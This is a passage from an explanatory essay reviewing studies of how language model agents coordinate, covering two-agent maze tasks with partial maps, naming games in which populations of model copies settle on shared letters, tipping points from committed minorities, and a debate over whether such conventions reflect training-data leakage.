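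Telling models to ask isn't enough either. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. A vague question is the equivalent of "Huh?" in a quiet room. The researchers used rewards to train a model in two skills, deciding when to ask and asking something useful. They judged a question by how much the user's reply raised the probability that a separate, unchanging model gave to the correct answer:

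$$\text{gain} = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{with reply}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{without reply})$$

If the reply to "Which Springfield?" raises that probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If the user's reply to "Can you say more?" adds nothing, the gain is zero. A second reward depended on whether the question had been ambiguous, so the model couldn't do well just by asking every time. Asking for clarification is another conversational habit that seems to depend on post-training.

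### Two agents with half a map each

A user who receives a bad answer can correct it, as the people in Shaikh and colleagues' logs often did, but two agents working without a user can only correct each other. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested how well 32 models could combine partial information by talking.

The task was to get through a maze on a grid of six squares by six. Each agent received a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could talk however they liked, but both had to agree on every move. They had 50 turns. If the shortest route from start to goal has length $a$, and the agents stop at a distance $b$ from the goal, their score is

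$$\frac{a-b}{a}$$

A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75, and one that reaches the goal scores 1.

The researchers first gave each model the whole maze to solve alone, then both partial maps. Only about a third of the models did significantly worse with two maps, so most could manage to combine the information. But almost all did worse when working with a copy of themselves. Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini reached the goal in about 1% of runs, although that model could solve such mazes alone. The main exception was GPT-5, whose copies succeeded 97% of the time. The researchers attributed the remaining failures to their grading software.

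In one conversation, two copies of Grok 3 misunderstood each other because one gave locations with the row first and the other read them with the column first. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same either way, so they didn't reveal the difference. The copies had learned from exactly the same text, but both conventions are common in writing, so they needed to agree on which one to use, and neither brought it up.

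### Pairs from different companies

If different conventions were the main problem, models from different companies should do worse together than copies of the same model do. These are the average scores for four models in every combination. The model on the left spoke first.

| First speaker | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | Grok 3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
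| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| **Grok 3 mini** | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The four pairs of copies average 0.67, while the mixed pairs average 0.74. Part of the difference comes from Claude, whose copies sometimes split up to explore separately, which the grading software couldn't handle. Without Claude, the averages are 0.74 for copies and 0.75 for mixed pairs, so pairing models from different companies didn't lower the average.

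In Cat and Dog, by contrast, programs nearly always succeeded when paired with themselves but did no better than guessing when paired with other companies' programs. Those programs could not discuss what the light meant. This suggests that talking can largely make up for the lack of shared conventions between separately trained models, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and the maze task may depend less on convention.

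Models from the same company may still work together slightly better. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini did about equally well with their own copies, scoring 0.36 and 0.39. When Gemini 2.5 Flash led the conversation, it scored 0.71 with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.58 with GPT-4.1 mini. Davidson and colleagues also found fewer disagreements between copies than between different models. When copies did disagree, they were just as likely as different models to be arguing about strategy or the meaning of their terms.

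Who spoke first often mattered more. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 spoke first, it explained its coordinate system, stated where they were starting and asked for the information it lacked. GPT-4.1 mini explained the map's symbols but didn't propose a way to describe locations. When GPT-4.1 mini spoke first, o3 tended to imitate its style and plan only a few moves ahead.

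The researchers then let o3 write only the opening message before a copy of GPT-4.1 mini took over. This substantially improved the results, although o3 had seen only half the maze and could not have revealed the route. Its message supplied a convention, and the weaker models mostly needed only to follow it.

Across 53 pairings, pairs that did more of this groundwork scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Model strength could explain this correlation, since stronger models tend to do more groundwork and to be better at mazes. But the association remained after the researchers controlled for model strength, and the experiment with o3's opening message makes it more plausible that groundwork improves scores.

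### Whether talking makes shared conventions unnecessary

Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with the same goal can simply announce their plans. Nobody gains by lying about such a plan or departing from it, so this is a serious objection to worrying about shared conventions at all. People rely on conventions partly because they can't discuss everything, but advanced AI systems can send and read far more information than people can. Better capabilities should therefore reduce most miscoordination, although they might make conflicts of interest worse.

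GPT-5's results support this. Its copies lost very little by working together, even on larger mazes, and all the models in Davidson and colleagues' study are now at least a year old. The mixed pairs support it too, since they did as well as copies. But the researchers paired GPT-5 only with itself and smaller OpenAI models, so its near-perfect score is for self-play. A capable agent may have a less capable partner, and with GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 reached the goal in 65% of runs when it spoke first and 51% when it spoke second.

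General capability also doesn't fully explain success. Copies of Grok 3 mini reached the goal in 82% of runs, while copies of the larger Grok 3 reached it in only 13%. Davidson and colleagues conclude that collaboration is a separate ability that current training doesn't develop enough. That seems right for the models they tested, but GPT-5's results suggest that companies can close the gap without waiting for a new kind of training.

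Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, tested some newer models on the mazes. GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% of them alone when it had the full map, but two copies with partial maps almost never succeeded, even though they could exchange full written messages. GPT-4.1 mini did equally badly. The test was harsher than the original because the agents had only a few rounds of messages for each move, and both models are small. Still, it shows that letting an agent write an unlimited message doesn't guarantee that its partner can use it.

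The agents did better with much shorter messages that gave a probability for each possible move. Suppose one agent recommends going right, but its partner has some evidence for going down. The partner should act on that evidence if the first agent is only 51% sure, but probably not if the first agent is 95% sure. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that moves given a 70% chance are correct about 70% of the time. The models' own estimates were poor, and sending them was usually no better than naming a move. When Shi and colleagues corrected the estimates using past conversations, the success rate at least doubled for all four models they tested.

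Some of that gain had little to do with understanding a partner. The mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was right or down 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4 nano, a rule of ignoring recommendations to go up or left worked about as well as the full correction. For GPT-5, the full correction worked slightly better.

### Where talking is not enough

Hammond and colleagues name several exceptions to their argument, including split-second decisions, which leave no time to talk. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres in two seconds, which may be too far if its software is waiting for an answer about which way to turn. Agents could agree in advance, but only with partners they know they will meet. Strangers on the road can follow a convention instead.

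Communication can also require too much computation. A language model normally has to process the conversation so far before each new message. If two agents exchange 50 messages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, the average message requires reading 2,450 earlier tokens, so the agents process about 122,500 tokens to exchange 5,000. This is manageable for one maze, but less so for a large group of agents that must consult each other about everything.

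Models also make poor use of the words they are allowed. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) gave each of two players up to 128 tokens, divided over two, four, eight or 16 turns. In one game, a player described a photograph so that the other could find it among six. Every model did worse on this game with more turns. More turns should never hurt, since players can spread the same description over several messages and the guesser can ask about whatever remains unclear. Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four turns on average when it could have used 16, because the players often stopped before checking their answer.

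Eisenstein and colleagues found much the same in newer Gemini models, though the models did better with more turns in a game about finding a person in two databases. Many of their successes in that game were lucky guesses. People did about as well as the models overall while using fewer tokens, so the limit on words doesn't explain all of the difficulty.

Clearing up a misunderstanding may also reveal information that an agent must protect. A hospital's agent that asks an insurer's agent, "Do you mean the patient with the liver transplant?" has already disclosed private medical information. It could ask for a reference number instead, but only if both organisations use the same numbers.

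The argument is weakest when agents don't notice that there is anything to settle. The two copies of Grok 3 had time to talk, no secrets and plenty of turns left. A question as short as "Row first?" would have solved their problem, but an agent asks it only if it realises that its partner might put the column first. Sending more information doesn't help if the agents interpret it differently and neither suspects this. *Knowing but Not Showing* found that models recognise ambiguity mainly when asked about it, which is a particular concern for agents working without a person.

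Hammond and colleagues suggest that safety-critical systems may need fixed protocols, which could specify details such as the order of coordinates. Davidson and colleagues reply that nobody can write a protocol for every situation or make every company use it. Agents could instead routinely check their terms at the start of a task, as o3 did. This takes one message, and they don't have to foresee which term will cause trouble, but it only covers the terms they think to define.

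Checking everything also has risks. Davidson and colleagues saw copies of Claude Sonnet 4 get stuck asking each other to confirm the move they had just agreed on. A pair that does this can use up its 50 turns before reaching the goal, even if neither copy misunderstands the other.

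## Groups of agents that settle on a shared name

The agents in the mazes and the copies of GPT-5 that agreed on names for tangrams in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* each had to reach an understanding with only one partner. A language or a rule of the road has to work among thousands of people, most of whom never meet. When a group of language models settles on a convention of this kind, the models may have inherited it from training text or made it by interacting. If groups inherit their conventions from the same text, they should all end up with the same ones, but they may end up with different ones if they make their own.

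Researchers study how groups settle on a shared name with the naming game. In the original computer simulation, each agent keeps a list of words for an object. At each step, the program picks a speaker and a hearer at random, and the speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer also has that word, both delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it. No agent sees the whole group or tries to make it agree, but the group still settles on a single word. Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli found in 2015 that groups of people can settle on a name in much the same way.

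Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, then gave a version of the game to language models. Most of their groups had 24 agents, all copies of one model, and each interaction went as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent reads the rules, a shuffled list of ten letters and a record of its last five interactions, including what its partners chose.
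3. Each chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. Each agent adds the result to its record and drops the oldest entry.

The prompt mentioned only a "Player 2", with whom the agent was supposedly playing 100 rounds. It did not mention that the partner kept changing or that there was a group.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, all now old. The agents rarely matched at first, but every group came to use a single letter. Groups of every model except Llama 2 did so within about 15 rounds, each long enough for a typical agent to play at least once. Llama 3 also reached agreement in groups of 200 and with all 26 letters to choose from.

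### Whether the same model always settles on the same name

A group will agree if all its members start with the same favourite. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, those with no history already preferred A, and their groups settled on A. Training text might provide this kind of shared first answer.

To rule out such favourites, Ashery and colleagues also ran the game with only two names, Q and M. They had each model choose thousands of times with an empty record and found no significant preference for either letter. They then ran 40 separate groups of each model and did the same for Llama 3 with three other pairs of names. The last column gives the coordination index, calculated across groups instead of players.

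| Model and names | Groups that chose the more common name | Groups that chose the other | Chance that two groups agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, M or Q | 40 (M) | 0 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, M or Q | 40 (M) | 0 | 100% |
| Llama 2, M or Q | 36 (M) | 4 | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, M or Q | 26 (M) | 14 | 53% |
| Llama 3, F or J | 24 (F) | 16 | 51% |
| Llama 3, X or Y | 40 (X) | 0 | 100% |
| Llama 3, Alice or Bob | 40 (Alice) | 0 | 100% |

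Identical training therefore doesn't always fix the convention. Two groups of Claude agents with the same pretraining, post-training and prompt had a 47% chance of settling on different letters. The groups differed only by chance, in which agents met and which letters they picked. Groups of Llama 3 agents choosing between F and J could also settle on different letters. When there were ten letters to choose from, no model always settled on the same one.

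In four of the seven rows, though, all 40 groups settled on the same name. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, since it appears in the group even when a single agent with no history shows no preference. They report such a bias for every model and every pair of names. This slightly overstates the evidence for two of the rows, where the groups split 26 to 14 and 24 to 16. Forty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the first about 8% of the time, and at least as uneven as the second more than a quarter of the time.

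The bias comes from how the agents react to their past interactions. After one interaction, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time, whichever letter was involved. After two failures, the agents favored M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, an agent with the same history but the letters swapped would have chosen Q 85% of the time, but it did so only 45% of the time. M therefore became slightly more common, which led to more successful matches on M, and agents almost always repeated those.

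It isn't clear where this asymmetry comes from. In all four pairs, the more common name comes first alphabetically. This might reflect a habit learned from text, but if every pair has a favourite, all four favourites would come first, or all four would come last, one time in eight by chance. A bias of this kind can arise without post-training. Ashery and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained, using two random strings as names. It had no preference at first, but after one interaction it chose one of the strings 63% of the time.

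The pretrained version, however, made little use of its record, repeating a successful string only about 58% of the time on average. A group of such agents would probably struggle to settle on a shared name. These conventions depend on agents repeating what has worked, and that habit may therefore come largely from post-training. However, the two versions were tested with different names, and the pretrained one ran in a compressed form.

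### When the pattern of meetings decides

In much larger groups, luck matters less and a slight bias is more likely to decide the outcome. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents choosing between two words, such as "he" and "she" or "tall" and "short". Querying a model for every move would have cost too much, so the simulations used earlier measurements of how likely four models were to choose each word after every possible record of five interactions.

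Passaro and colleagues also compared groups in which any two agents could meet with groups in which each agent could meet only a few fixed neighbours. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most of the time in every kind of network. This count excludes two word pairs for which Llama 3.1 agents did not reliably settle on one word.

Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. Groups of 1,000 agents settled on "she" 95% of the time when any two agents could meet, but on "he" 71% of the time when each agent had four neighbours. With four neighbours each, groups of 100,000 agents always settled on "he". The model and its training were the same in both cases, so the reversal must have come from which agents could meet. Such reversals were rare, and for most word pairs a large group's convention was predictable from the model.

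### How few agents can overturn a name

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds on to its convention. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only successful matches on one letter, then introduced a few "committed" agents that always chose the other letter, whatever happened. These are the smallest numbers of committed agents that converted everyone else:

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
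|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In a similar experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25%. Claude's was close to that for both letters, as one might expect of a model with no strong bias towards either.

The oddest result is the zero for Llama 3.1, where a group in which everyone used Q, and had always succeeded with it, drifted to M without any committed agents. Lewis's definition of a convention requires an equally acceptable alternative, and Q was hardly one for Llama 3.1 if the group abandoned it under those conditions. M was therefore closer to a shared preference than to a convention. Claude's choice between the two letters fits the definition much better.

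The position of the committed agents also matters. Passaro and colleagues built networks in which a few agents, called hubs, had far more neighbours than the rest. In the most uneven networks, the typical tipping point was 16% when the committed agents were placed at random, 35% when they had the fewest neighbours and only 3% when they were the hubs. The researchers note that Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, has a very hierarchical structure, so a few well-connected agents there could perhaps change a convention that most others follow.

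### Whether the models were recalling the answer

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that the models created anything. They point out that the program contains the naming game's usual rule that agents who match keep only the matching word. They argue that this rule makes it trivial that an agent picks the same word again.

Their main objection is that the models may already have learned how such games end, because the training data probably includes the large social science literature on coordination games. To test this, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked each one ten times whether the setup resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice.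 They did less well at predicting that everyone would converge, though many did. In the example that Barrie and Törnberg print, GPT-4.1 answered all three questions correctly but did not use the term "naming game".

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends the rule about matching words as a standard part of the game. It adds that the rule applies equally to all words, so it can't explain why groups favour one. Llama 3.1's responses to a single interaction also suggest that the model would repeat a successful letter even without the rule.

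They respond to the main objection by arguing that the models misidentified the game. When they asked several models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, every answer was one player. GPT-4.1 had said that rational players would "lock in" to their first success, which works for two players but would prevent a group from agreeing. If Ana and Ben match on F, Cleo and Dan match on J, and all four keep their letters for good, Ana will never match Cleo. The whole group of agents did reach agreement, so they can't have been following that strategy rigidly.

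This is a good answer to the claim that the models were reproducing a group result from their training text. It doesn't rule out that they had learned a simpler rule from that text, such as "repeat what worked, and otherwise copy your partner". A group that follows this rule can converge even if its members have no information that the group exists. Ashery and colleagues more or less accept this, calling it a natural inference from the prompt. They also correctly cite the committed minorities as evidence that the agents were responding to events, but agents that copy a partner after a failure would respond to events too.

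Barrie and Törnberg's test has its own weakness. A model may recognise a game when asked about it but not use that knowledge while playing, much as models often failed to act on ambiguity they could recognise. Barrie and Törnberg also acknowledge a similar problem with people, since economics students have studied these games and are more likely to play them as the theory predicts. We don't usually conclude from this that the students' agreements aren't real.

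The argument from shared text depends less on whether the agreement was "spontaneous" than on what the text could have determined. Barrie and Törnberg make it plausible that models learn a method for reaching agreement in training. But no textbook specifies whether a group should choose F or J, and Llama 3's groups split 24 to 16. Training most likely supplies the method and often a bias, while interaction settles whatever the bias leaves open.

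### Groups that keep several names

Agents that agree with their neighbours may still disagree with the rest of the group. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 naming games with groups of 16 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent could meet only three fixed neighbours and remembered its last two, five or ten interactions. Half the networks mixed the agents fairly well. The other half, which the researchers call centralised, mostly consisted of tight clusters with few links between them. These are the shares of interactions that succeeded by the end:

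| Interactions remembered | Well-mixed networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.1% |

A group can have a success rate of around 90% and still be deeply split. For example, two clusters of eight agents might each use their own letter, with only two links between the clusters. Of the network's 24 links, the agents match on the 22 within clusters, or 92%. But two agents drawn at random from the whole group would match only 47% of the time.

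The groups did split in this way. More letters survived in the clustered networks than in the well-mixed ones, and more survived when agents remembered more. Agents with a long memory keep using a letter after their neighbours have stopped, and a long memory also helps a cluster settle quickly on its own letter. When agents remembered ten interactions, the clustered groups settled after 190 rounds on average and the well-mixed groups after 615, but the clusters settled on different letters. Agents that linked different clusters did worst, because their neighbours used different letters.

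Sparse connections don't always cause such splits. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, agents with only four neighbours nearly always reached full agreement, though it could take up to 12 times as long. Those agents chose between two words instead of ten letters, had random neighbours instead of tight clusters, and could play for far longer. But in experiments with people, groups with four random neighbours each did not reach a common name.

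Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared two simple rules for how the agents chose. One picks the letter that recent partners have used most, and the other picks the letter that has earned the agent the most points. If an agent plays F and its partner plays J, the first rule favors J, while the second only counts against F. The first rule described the agents' choices better. They behaved as if they were predicting their partners' choices, as Schelling's couple had to, but they based their predictions on their partners' recent moves and not on anything they had read.

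Models from other companies used the record in the same way. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 240 records from fairly early in the games, before most groups had settled. Claude chose the same letter as Gemini 95% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 94% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Many of the records probably pointed clearly to one letter, so the test may have been easy. Still, this is some of the better evidence that models from different companies share something useful for coordination. Here they share a way of learning from partners, which produces the same answer only if they have seen the same moves.

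### Three agents and a decaying notebook

Groups can also develop habits when nobody rewards them for matching. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave three agents a shared store of text and told them only to "Explore and play!" The agents remembered nothing from one turn to the next. They could send messages and save text, but the program gradually scrambled the letters in whatever they saved and deleted it after about 16 turns. A phrase could last longer only if an agent read it and saved it again.

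Jones and Hauert ran ten groups for 100 turns each. Five contained two copies of Moonshot's Kimi and one of Google's Gemini, and five contained one each of Claude, Kimi and Gemini. The groups kept using their own expressions for long periods, such as "Memory Palace" in one and "Void Garden" in another. The lists of these expressions exaggerate the differences between groups, because Jones and Hauert excluded any term that appeared in more than one group. Almost all the groups also started labelling their notes by turn number, presumably because the prompt gave them the number.

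How the groups stored text is better evidence that identical models can develop different habits. Some groups kept adding to a few long documents. Others wrote new notes every turn from a template, and a couple created hundreds of descriptive labels, often for notes that nobody read again. Both combinations of models produced all three habits. An agent from a group that kept everything in one long document might not know where to look in another group's store, even if the same three models had filled it. But there were only ten groups, and Jones and Hauert did not run a version without decay, so the cause of these habits remains uncertain.

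### Groups that form apart and later meet

Weber and Camerer's merged firms slowed down because two pairs of students had developed different names. No published experiment seems to have had groups of language models form conventions separately and then merge. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's clusters come closest, but they were connected from the start. Ashery and colleagues leave even groups that mix different models to future work.

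If two groups of 24 agents have settled on different letters and any agent can then meet any other, about half of the first meetings will fail, because each agent has 23 possible partners from its own group and 24 from the other. Judging by the results so far, agents that copy their partners after failures should recover, perhaps faster than the students did. If the model has a strong bias, as Llama 3.1 had towards M, the merged group will probably end up with the favoured letter whichever group was larger. The figures for committed minorities are only a rough guide to how many newcomers it takes to change a group's letter, since ordinary newcomers can switch letters themselves.

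Recovery would be less likely if only a few agents from each group ever met. Both letters might then remain in use, with the few that meet failing most often. If agents from the two groups have to act together only once, they will have no chance to recover.

Groups of agents from different companies could agree more or less often. All four models in Ashery and colleagues' experiment favoured M over Q, so a group of Llama 3 agents and a group of Claude agents would have agreed about 65% of the time. But when there were ten letters to choose from, the models' favourites differed.

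The experiment would be easy to run because Ashery and colleagues already start their groups with a record of successful matches on one letter. They could give half the agents a record of matches on Q and the other half a record of matches on M. To include any effect of the groups' real histories, they could instead merge groups that had each settled on a letter by themselves, and compare pairs of groups that chose different letters with pairs that chose the same one.
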